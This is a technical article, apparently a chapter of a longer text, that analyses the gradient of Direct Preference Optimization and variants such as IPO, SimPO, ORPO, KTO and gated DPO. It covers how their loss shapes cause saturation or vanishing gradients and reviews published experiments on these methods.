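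Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log ratio of probabilities does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues also extended the derivation from pairs to rankings of several responses, where the partition function cancels in the same way.

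DPO and RLHF have the same best policy if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the policy is flexible enough and the preference pairs cover the relevant responses. They may still approach that policy at different speeds.

### What DPO was meant to fix

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid the complexity and instability of RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same reasons for the wider interest in DPO. Vanishing gradients were not a stated motive. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* appeared in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper.

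The DPO paper's theoretical criticism of policy gradients concerns their variance. Rafailov and colleagues rewrote the RLHF objective as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$, which puts the reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$ inside the expectation. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it acts as a baseline. It doesn't change the best policy, but without it the policy gradient could have high variance and make learning unstable.

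A learned value model, as in PPO, can replace this term. Earlier work instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating the term from a single sample. DPO does not need a baseline.

This argument is about noise, and removing noise does not enlarge a small true gradient. Whether DPO also helps with small gradients depends on the gradient of the DPO loss.

### The factors of the gradient

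The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$. The reference model does not depend on $\theta$, so differentiating the margin leaves only the policy's log-probabilities. Gradient descent on the DPO loss therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\,\beta \cdot \underbrace{\sigma(-m_\theta)}_{\text{weight factor}} \cdot \underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{difference factor}}\Big]$$

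The DPO paper states the gradient correctly in its main text, but the appendix that derives it swaps the two responses inside the logistic function. That swap would make the weight grow with the margin instead of shrinking.

The weight factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the margin. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. As *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, pairs with a low margin therefore get stronger updates. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin starts at zero and every weight at 0.5. This is true even of a pair whose dispreferred response is a thousand times more likely than the preferred one, because the margin measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

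The difference factor raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. Each term in this factor is the gradient of a log-probability, $\nabla \pi / \pi$, which divides by the response's own probability. The policy gradient also contains this division, but averaging over sampled responses multiplies each term by $\pi$, which cancels the division and leaves unlikely responses with almost no influence. DPO takes its pairs from a dataset, so its gradient has no such factor of $\pi$ and the division remains.

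Beta appears twice in the gradient, as a multiplier in front and inside the margin. A smaller beta makes the first steps smaller but lets the policy move further from the reference model before the weight factor shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe a family of losses that includes DPO and several of its variants. In this family, the loss on a pair is a convex function of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, so by the chain rule its gradient is the slope of that function times the same difference factor. A variant can change how strongly each pair counts and when training on it stops, but it cannot change the difference factor or add information that the pairs lack.

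### How the gradient can become small

With beta fixed, the DPO gradient is small if the weight factor is close to zero, if the gradients of the two responses nearly cancel, or if the preference pairs are uninformative.

The weight factor tends to zero as the margin grows. This is desirable up to a point, since a pair that the policy has already learned needs no more training. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one without such a weight. On summarisation prompts, it produced the word "when" over and over, which they attributed to pushing down probabilities without limit. The vanishing weight partly guards against this, but whether it vanishes at the right moment depends on the shape of the loss.

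Tokens that both responses share at the beginning contribute nothing to the difference factor, because their gradients are identical and cancel. Responses with different wording can also have similar gradients. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) considers pairs in which the model wrote both responses. It treats the gradient of a response's log-probability as a smooth function of the model's internal representation of that response. As the two representations converge, so do the gradients, and the difference factor tends to zero. Removing duplicates does not prevent this if the responses are paraphrases, which a capable model writes easily.

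This is only approximately true of real models, as the case of two one-token responses shows. Each token's logit is the dot product of the token's own vector, called its unembedding, and a hidden vector that the network computes from the text so far. Increasing one logit and decreasing the other changes the hidden vector in proportion to the difference between the two unembeddings. If these are nearly equal, little of the gradient reaches the rest of the network. But the unembeddings still receive full-size updates in opposite directions, so the gradient shrinks without disappearing. Pairs like this can also lower the probability of the preferred response, which is worse than slow learning.

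**Pairs without signal.** Suppose judges prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability $q$, and let $m$ be the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. Averaging the update over both possible labels gives

$$\beta\,\big(q - \sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

At the start of training, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.5. If the two responses are equally good, $q$ is also 0.5 and the average update is zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 gives $q - 0.5 = 0.23$, while a difference of 0.01 gives only 0.0025. If all the responses in a dataset have almost the same reward, DPO therefore has a small gradient for much the same reason as reinforcement finetuning does.

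The exception is a program that always picks the response with the higher score. It gives $q = 1$ however small the difference, so the first update has its full size. In the 2025 experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the reward model with perfect ranking but squeezed scores worked poorly for policy gradients. If it had labelled pairs for DPO, its labels would have been exactly as good as those of the model it imitated, because both ranked every pair the same way. However, DPO then treats a trivial difference in quality just like a large one.

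### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each a single token. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.599 and 0.4. A earns a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0.

For the policy gradient, the single-token formula from the previous section gives a derivative of $0.001 \times (1 - 0.001)$ for A's logit, or about 0.001, which shrinks in proportion to A's probability. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used a three-response example to show that this dependence is unavoidable. With rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and a probability of $2\epsilon$ for the best response, the length of the whole gradient is at most $3\epsilon$, although the average reward is almost one point below the best possible.

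SFT with A as the target gives a derivative of 0.999 for A's logit. DPO on the pair "A over B" with a beta of 0.1 gives $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$ at the start, whatever A's probability is. The last factor is exactly 1 because the derivative of $\log \pi_A$ with respect to A's logit is $1 - \pi_A$ and that of $\log \pi_B$ is $-\pi_A$, so subtracting the second from the first cancels $\pi_A$.

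The important feature of these numbers is how they change with A's probability. The twentyfold difference between SFT and DPO does not show that SFT is twenty times better, because raising DPO's learning rate twentyfold would make up for it. But no single learning rate can correct for the policy gradient's dependence on A's probability, because the probability of a good response varies between prompts and changes during training.

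The table shows how this affects training speed, using exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty for the policy gradient. The DPO dataset contains both "A over B" and "A over C". The average derivative for A's logit is still 0.05.

| Method | Derivative for A's logit, A at 0.001 | Derivative for A's logit, A at 0.00001 | Steps until A reaches 50%, from 0.001 | Steps until A reaches 50%, from 0.00001 |
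|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.001 | 0.00001 | about 670 | about 66,000 |
| SFT on A | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 5 | about 8 |
| DPO on both pairs | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 110 | about 220 |

When A is a hundred times less likely, policy gradient needs about a hundred times as many steps, but DPO needs only twice as many. Razin and colleagues proved a similar contrast between reinforcement finetuning and SFT for linear classifiers, and DPO behaves like SFT in this example.

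DPO still takes longer when A is less likely because an equal change in a logit does not produce an equal change in probability. A formula in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this explicit. For small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits, the probability of response $i$ changes by

$$\Delta \pi_i = \pi_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi_j\, \Delta z_j\Big)$$

One DPO step on "A over B" raises A's probability from 0.001 to about 0.00108, an increase of 8%. The percentage would be about the same from any small starting value, so the probability initially grows exponentially over repeated steps. One policy-gradient step, also starting from 0.001, raises it by only about 0.15%, and that percentage is proportional to A's probability.

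If "A over B" were the only pair, training would work much less well. After 77 steps A would be as likely as B, but each would have a probability of only about 5%, and C's would have risen from 40% to 89%. Training lowers B's logit without changing C's, so most of the probability that B loses goes to C, which is as bad as B. Even when the gradient doesn't vanish, it improves the policy only to the extent that the pairs describe what is good.

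### Longer responses and where the pairs come from

For longer responses, the exact independence holds only at the first token where the two responses differ. Both responses have the same preceding text at that position, so the terms that depend on the policy's probabilities cancel, as they did for A and B. At later positions the preceding texts differ, and the terms no longer cancel. For each later token in the preferred response, the derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to that token's logit is one minus the token's probability. This is close to 1 for an unlikely token and small only for a token to which the policy already assigns high probability.

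Unlike the expected policy gradient, the DPO gradient does not multiply any of these terms by the probability of the whole response, which may be around $10^{-60}$.

*3D-Properties* (2024) shows that whether the division by $\pi$ makes the gradient explode depends on which variable one differentiates with respect to. When the dispreferred response becomes very unlikely, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that response's probability becomes extremely large, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability becomes very small. For individual tokens, however, the gradients from the two responses are of similar size. A network adjusts probabilities through logits, where the softmax cancels the division by $\pi$, so the token-level result is the better guide to whether training is numerically stable.

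This helps only if the dataset contains A. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling two responses to each prompt from the reference model and asking people to compare them. When A has a probability of 0.001, exactly one of the two responses is A in about 0.2% of pairs. The other pairs contribute nothing to the derivative for A's logit, so its average over the whole dataset is about $0.002 \times 0.05$, or 0.0001. This is even smaller than the policy gradient, and it is again proportional to A's probability. DPO removes this dependence from the update on a given pair, but it can return through the way people collect pairs, whether they sample them from the reference model or from the current policy during training.

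A dataset from another source can contain responses that the policy would almost never generate, because a person or a stronger model may have written them. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would often want to reuse public preference datasets. If the model that produced the responses was unavailable, they first ran SFT on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference model. This makes the preferred responses more likely before DPO begins. When this pipeline succeeds on responses that were initially very unlikely, SFT may be part of the reason.

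### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, given the first two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set.

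The experiment compared methods by the reward each achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model, since a policy can usually earn more reward by moving further from that model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot fully explain the difference. The difference could still reflect how well PPO was tuned, since the comparison included only four settings of its KL target.

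The IMDb result is also weak evidence about vanishing gradients. Razin and colleagues found that, with a pretrained GPT-2, the vast majority of IMDb prompts already had either a fairly large reward standard deviation or a high average reward. The DPO experiment used a larger GPT-2 after supervised finetuning on the reviews, which should make prompts with a low reward standard deviation even rarer. DPO's advantage there must have come mostly from something other than avoiding vanishing gradients.

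For the second task, summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, they used a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that had already been through SFT. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, which was the best setting for PPO. At high temperatures PPO's performance could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO was much less sensitive to temperature. They had barely tuned beta, so DPO may have had room to improve.

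DPO's results against PPO depended on the judge and the judge's instructions. When DPO at a temperature of 0.25 was compared directly with PPO at zero, people preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when its prompt called for a concise summary, but only 47% when the prompt did not mention length. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the prompt that called for concision for their main results. With that prompt, GPT-4's choices matched people's 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

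They also applied the summarisation models to CNN/Daily Mail news articles without further training. With summaries sampled at a temperature of zero, GPT-4 preferred DPO's to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, even though PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

The third task was to answer single questions from a dataset of 170,000 dialogues Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. With Pythia-2.8B, DPO did about as well as a much more compute-intensive method that generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Of the computationally efficient methods, only DPO improved on the preferred responses in the test set.

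According to Lambert, people didn't find the data and settings that made DPO work well until about the autumn of 2023. Two openly released models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then helped start a wave of DPO research. Later comparisons with better-tuned PPO were less favourable to DPO.

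## How the shape of the loss decides when learning stops

In DPO, the weight factor $\sigma(-m)$ determines how much training on a pair with margin $m$ still changes the policy. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 4 means that training has shifted the log-ratio difference by 40, so the preferred response has become about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times more likely relative to the dispreferred one. If each response has 200 tokens, however, changing every token's probability by about 10% is enough to produce this shift.

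This shrinking of the weight, called saturation, can end training too early. Unlike the vanishing policy gradient, it cannot prevent training from starting, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5.

### When a small weight is harmful

A small weight does no harm if the policy has learned all it can from the pair. Suppose the true reward difference is 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges choose the better response 98.2% of the time, and the average DPO update reaches zero at a margin of exactly 4.

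But the margin only measures movement away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the dispreferred of two 200-token responses $e^{50}$ times as likely as the preferred one, a difference of 0.25 in log-probability per token. At a margin of 4 and a beta of 0.1, the dispreferred response is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely, yet the weight has fallen to 0.018. If the true reward difference is 4, this is the correct solution to the KL-penalised objective, which trades reward against distance from the reference model, but it doesn't give a developer a policy that favours the better response.

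A large margin can also come entirely from a fall in the dispreferred response's probability, with the lost probability going to a third response that is no better. And a policy can memorise its training pairs, so that their weights are close to zero while its margins on new pairs stay small.

### A common form for pairwise losses

In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), Tang and colleagues write many pairwise losses as a single function of the margin:

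$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(m_\theta)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. The weight factor is $-f'(m)$, and the rest of the gradient is the same as in DPO. The table compares three choices of $f$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar and colleagues, 2023), and SLiC from *SLiC-HF* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

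| Loss | $f(m)$ | Weight $-f'(m)$ | At −4 | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 2 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| IPO | $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ | $1-2m$ | 9 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 below a margin of 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because a different learning rate can make up for a constant factor between losses. The IPO row omits a factor of $1/\beta^2$ for this reason. The original SLiC loss uses log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a supervised term, but its hinge has the same shape.

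As a pair's margin grows, its weight fades gradually under DPO, drops to exactly zero under SLiC, and becomes negative under IPO, where training then narrows the margin again. A pair that has moved the wrong way, to a margin of −4, has twice its initial weight under DPO, nine times under IPO and the same weight under SLiC. If that pair is mislabelled, it therefore influences the update far more under IPO than under the other two losses.

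### IPO's argument about unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to address a weakness they saw in DPO. If a share $q$ of the judgements on a pair favours the first response, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the IPO loss is lowest at $q - \tfrac12$.

| Share of judgements for the first response | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
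| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.5 |

When the judgements are unanimous, no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. Changing beta does not help, because beta only converts margins into log ratios, and an infinite margin divided by any beta is still infinite. The KL penalty in the original objective was meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, but here it no longer limits how far the policy can move away.

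This is the usual case. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. A pair with a single judgement is always unanimous, even if half of all judges would have disagreed. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data has the same problem in principle, but Azar and colleagues argued that RLHF suffers less in practice because reward models tend to underfit.

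The argument concerns where the loss is lowest, which says little about how far a real training run gets. If the difference factor stays constant and the steps are small, a pair's margin after time $t$ satisfies

$$m + e^m - 1 = kt$$

where $k$ is a constant proportional to $\beta^2$. If a margin of 2 takes one hour to reach, a margin of 4 takes about seven hours, 6 takes two days and 10 takes fifteen weeks. Saturation slows the growth so much that the margin stays moderate in any run of ordinary length.

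Beta does matter over a finite run. In the same calculation, training takes 2.7 times as long to reach a log-ratio difference of 4 with a beta of 0.1 as with 0.5. But it takes 2.2 times as long to reach a difference of 10 with a beta of 0.5 as with 0.1, because the loss saturates sooner at the higher beta.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026) also found that margins stay moderate in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with DPO for five epochs on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. With a beta of 0.1, the average log-ratio difference at evaluation was 14.45, which gives a margin of about 1.4. But the log-probability of the preferred responses had already fallen by 11.90, so DPO can do damage long before its margins become extreme.

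In the same setting, IPO raised the average log-ratio difference by 8.48. This is less than under DPO but more than 5, the value that minimises the IPO loss when beta is 0.1. One would expect the average on new pairs to be at most 5, so the implementation may have scaled the loss differently from the published formula.

IPO sets the same finite target of 0.5 for every pair, as Rho (2025) observes in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. This exaggerates the difference between two responses of nearly equal quality and understates the difference between a good response and a terrible one. In Rho's summarisation experiment, a third method beat IPO by a much wider margin than it beat DPO, which suggests that IPO's target was a poor fit for that task.

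### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), removes the reference model and replaces each response's log-probability with its average per token. Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the two averages. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin. Dividing by length prevents a long response from having a very negative score simply because it contains more tokens. It also divides each response's gradient by its length, so SimPO changes the difference factor as well as the weight.

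SimPO's weight factor is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(a_w - a_l))$, which depends on how the policy currently ranks the two responses, not on how far it has moved from the initial model. In the earlier example with two 200-token responses, DPO's weight fell to 0.018 while the dispreferred response was still 22,000 times as likely. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO's weight at the same point is 0.75, so training continues. Conversely, a pair that the initial model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has a small weight from the first step.

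SimPO's two settings, $\beta$ and the target, are difficult to choose. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train Pythia-2.8B on pairs with a small gap in quality, with $\beta = 2$, and the win rate was 3.2% with a target of 6, 46.9% with a target of 3 and 49.5% with a target of 1. When they used pairs with a large gap and $\beta = 10$, the win rate stayed between 30% and 31.5% for all three targets.

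They concluded that the right target depends on the gap in the data, but the experiment cannot establish this because $\beta$ also changed. With $\beta = 2$, a target of 6 requires the preferred response's tokens to be about 20 times as likely on average as the other response's. With $\beta = 10$, the same target requires a factor of only 1.8. A factor of 20 is practically impossible to reach, so the weight stays near 1. That makes the loss resemble the unlikelihood training that produced meaningless text in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, which may be why the win rate collapsed.

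A larger beta also filters pairs more strongly. If the preferred response leads by 0.5 in average log-probability and there is no target, SimPO's weight is 0.076 with $\beta = 5$ and 0.007 with $\beta = 10$. Fan and colleagues use this filtering to explain earlier DPO results from *β-DPO* (Wu and colleagues, 2024). As beta rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on small-gap pairs but rose from 7% to 31% on large-gap pairs, so no single saturation point suited both datasets.

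Fan and colleagues' own method, ξ-DPO, replaces beta and gamma with one target, $\xi$, for a relative gap:

$$\rho = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Training treats the denominator as a constant. The gap always lies between −1 and 1. A gap of 0.35, for example, corresponds to average token probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.26. The target, $\xi$, is set from the initial model's gaps, at the 95th percentile for data with small gaps and the 99.9th for data with large ones, so almost every pair starts below it. The loss is the squared distance to the target, but a LeakyReLU function makes the gradient nearly zero for pairs beyond it.

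To test what should happen to such pairs, they ran an ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions on which a language model judges the responses. The near-zero gradient gave 57.5% and an exactly zero gradient gave 57.2%. An ordinary squared loss, which pulls pairs back towards the target as IPO does, gave 21.7%, below the 24.0% the model scored before preference training. For this loss, pulling pairs back was very harmful, while it hardly mattered whether the gradient faded gradually or dropped to exactly zero. IPO itself scored 40.6% in the same comparison, so not every loss that pulls pairs back does this badly.

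ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne's *ORPO* (2024), also drops the reference model, but combines a preference term with SFT on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $P_w = e^{a_w}$ and $P_l = e^{a_l}$ are the average token probabilities, and $P/(1-P)$ is the odds. The preference term saturates as the odds ratio grows. The weight falls to 0.018 only when the preferred response's odds are about 55 times those of the rejected response, for example when their average token probabilities are 0.7 and 0.04. Two reasonably fluent responses will rarely differ that much. Even if they do, the SFT term still raises the probability of the preferred response, so learning continues after the preference term saturates.

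### KTO and gradients that fade at both extremes

Ethayarajh and colleagues' *KTO* (2024) uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, which are easier to collect than pairs. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares a response's implicit reward with a baseline:

$$u = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0$$

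where $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss is $\lambda_D(1-\sigma(u))$ for a desirable response and $\lambda_U(1-\sigma(-u))$ for an undesirable one, where the two coefficients set the importance of each kind. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant. Apart from these coefficients and beta, the size of the gradient with respect to the response's log-probability is

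$$\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$$

The weight is 0.25 at $u = 0$, 0.105 at $\pm 2$ and 0.018 at $\pm 4$. A desirable response with $u = 4$ needs little further training, but one with $u = -4$ gets the same small weight even though it is far from where it should be. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this shape protects against noisy labels. If training on the rest of the data keeps lowering the probability of a response labelled desirable, the label may well be wrong, and KTO largely ignores the example, whereas DPO would increase its weight. But the loss treats a correct example that conflicts with simpler patterns in the data the same way, so KTO may also ignore the hard cases from which the policy has most to learn.

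The formula has the same form as $p(1-p)$, the gradient that kept the policy with a success rate of one in ten thousand from improving. But $u$ measures change from the reference model, so even an extremely unlikely desirable response starts at $u = 0$, where its weight is highest, and KTO avoids the policy gradient's slow start. The weight can shrink later even if the response's probability stays the same, because the baseline rises as the policy moves away from the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, an estimated divergence of 20 puts a response whose probability hasn't changed at $u = -2$, which reduces its weight by more than half.

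### Different targets for different pairs

Several later methods adjust the loss for each pair because one saturation point cannot suit both near-ties and obvious choices. Two of them appear to adjust it in opposite directions.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which raises the target for pairs whose responses the policy already separates clearly and lowers it for ambiguous pairs. It chooses the targets in each batch by minimising the preference loss plus a penalty for unequal targets. Suppose the common target is 1. Lowering it to 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 0 reduces that pair's weight from 0.73 to 0.62. Raising it to 1.5 for a pair with a margin of 3 increases that pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.18. In this example the ambiguous pair still has the larger weight, but the difference is smaller than before.

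Sun and colleagues reasoned that ambiguous pairs often have unreliable labels. They tested this by flipping 10% or 20% of the labels when training Mistral-7B-Instruct. Averaged over their benchmarks, γ-PO beat plain SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. The advantage should have grown with added noise if the method worked mainly by resisting noise, but it was smaller at both noise levels than with the original labels.

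Rho instead sets out to strengthen pairs with a small difference in reward and weaken those with a large one. A separate reward model estimates the difference $h$ between the preferred and dispreferred responses, and each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when $h$ is close to zero and below 1 when it is far from zero. If $h$ is strongly negative, meaning the reward model's scores strongly contradict the label, $w$ is set to 1 to keep it from growing too large. The multiplier does not depend on the policy, so it changes how much a pair counts but not the logistic curve or its saturation.

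Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured net win rate, the share of wins minus the share of losses, against the untuned model. DPO scored 42% to 45%, depending on the sampling temperature. Weakening only the large-difference pairs gave 48% to 52%, and strengthening only the small-difference pairs gave 80% to 83%.

The formula suggests another explanation for this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence against Sun and colleagues' approach. With $c = 4$, a value Rho used in a stress test, no pair's weight rises by more than about 42%, but the weight falls by 93% when the reward model favours the dispreferred response by 1. Much of the benefit may therefore come from nearly removing pairs whose labels contradict the reward model. If so, both methods reduce the influence of doubtful labels but identify them differently. Rho weakens obvious pairs less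 than it may seem to, since a pair whose label agrees with the reward model always keeps at least half its weight.

Khorasani and colleagues take the strength of each preference from human annotators, who had recorded how much better the preferred response was. They also learn a scale $q$ for each prompt, meant to reflect how uncertain its comparisons are. For a pair with target $\gamma$, the weight becomes

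$$\frac{1}{q}\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{m-\gamma}{q}\right)$$

A larger scale flattens the curve. If the margin exceeds its target by 4, raising the scale from 1 to 2 increases the weight from 0.018 to 0.06. If the margin falls short by 4, the same change reduces the weight from 0.98 to 0.44. Learning on an uncertain prompt therefore saturates later and is less affected by an apparent error.

Most datasets have too few comparisons per prompt to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. Five auxiliary policies were each trained on four fifths of the prompts, and each policy's margins were measured on the remaining fifth. A small network then learned to predict the scale from features of the prompt, with the scale limited to between 0.5 and 2.

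Khorasani and colleagues tested their method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 test prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, using a reward model as the judge. Their best version won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO, while the same version with every scale fixed at 1 won 56.6%. Both versions averaged log-probabilities over response length. Without that averaging, the learned scale added only about one percentage point. They also showed mathematically that differences in response length alone can lead the network to assign different scales, so some of what it learns without averaging may be unrelated to uncertainty.

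They also re-ran γ-PO, applied to DPO. It won 54.6% of comparisons with plain DPO using a 1-billion-parameter model, but only 49.8% using the 8-billion-parameter model, so it had no advantage with the larger model. This is weak evidence against γ-PO, because they did not exhaustively retune the earlier methods and each result comes from one training seed. Still, it suggests that the benefit of adjusting targets depends on the data and settings.

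### Measurements of saturation

Mouiche and Bahi measured the weight factor directly during training. They were concerned about pairs whose dispreferred response has already become very unlikely. Pushing it down further teaches the policy little, but increases the margin and so reduces the weight on the preferred response too. Their method multiplies the dispreferred response's log ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

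$$m^{\mathrm{gate}} = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - g\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The gate is near 1 while the dispreferred response is reasonably likely and falls toward 0 as the response becomes unlikely. One version measures this likelihood with the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The other uses their 10th percentile, which can show that a few tokens are very unlikely when an average might not. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the policy isn't trained to lower its loss by changing the gate.

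Suppose the preferred response's log-probability has not changed and the dispreferred response's has fallen by 40. With a beta of 0.1, ordinary DPO has a margin of 4 and a weight of 0.018. With both gates at their default settings, the percentile gate cannot fall below 0.44, which gives a margin of 1.75 and a weight of 0.15, while the mean gate can fall to 0.007, which keeps the weight at 0.49.

The experiments used four models and two preference datasets. The table shows how far the average weight factor, measured on held-out pairs, fell over the first 4,500 training examples.

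| Dataset | Model | DPO | Mean gate | Percentile gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Pythia-410M | 43.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Anthropic-HH | Qwen-0.5B | 46.9% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Anthropic-HH | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Anthropic-HH | LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Pythia-410M | 63.0% | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen-0.5B | 67.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen1.5-7B | 21.2% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
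| UltraFeedback | LLaMA-7B | 5.0% | 6.5% | 14.3% |

The average weight under DPO starts at 0.5, and the largest fall leaves it at about 0.16. Saturation had slowed learning considerably in the two small models but had not stopped it. Some individual pairs may have had almost no weight despite this average, and the weights on the training pairs themselves may have fallen further.

Saturation was much weaker in the two 7-billion-parameter models, but this does not show that large models resist it. All four models were trained with the same learning rate, and LLaMA-7B changed too little to have saturated. On Anthropic-HH, its log-probabilities fell by only 0.06 for preferred responses and 0.88 for dispreferred ones.

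Gating slowed the decline in seven of the eight settings. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where there was little saturation to delay. Mouiche and Bahi describe the effect as a delay because the gate never closes completely. If the dispreferred response keeps losing probability, the margin still grows without limit and the weight tends to zero. With a fixed gate of 0.44, the response's log-probability has to fall about 2.3 times as far to contribute as much to the margin as it would under DPO.

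It is less clear whether the delay itself improves the model, because the gate also weakens the push against dispreferred responses and the experiments do not separate the two effects. The gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but each win rate comes from only 30 prompts, and Mouiche and Bahi report that both kinds of model often fell into repetitive loops.

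## Why the preferred response can become less likely during training

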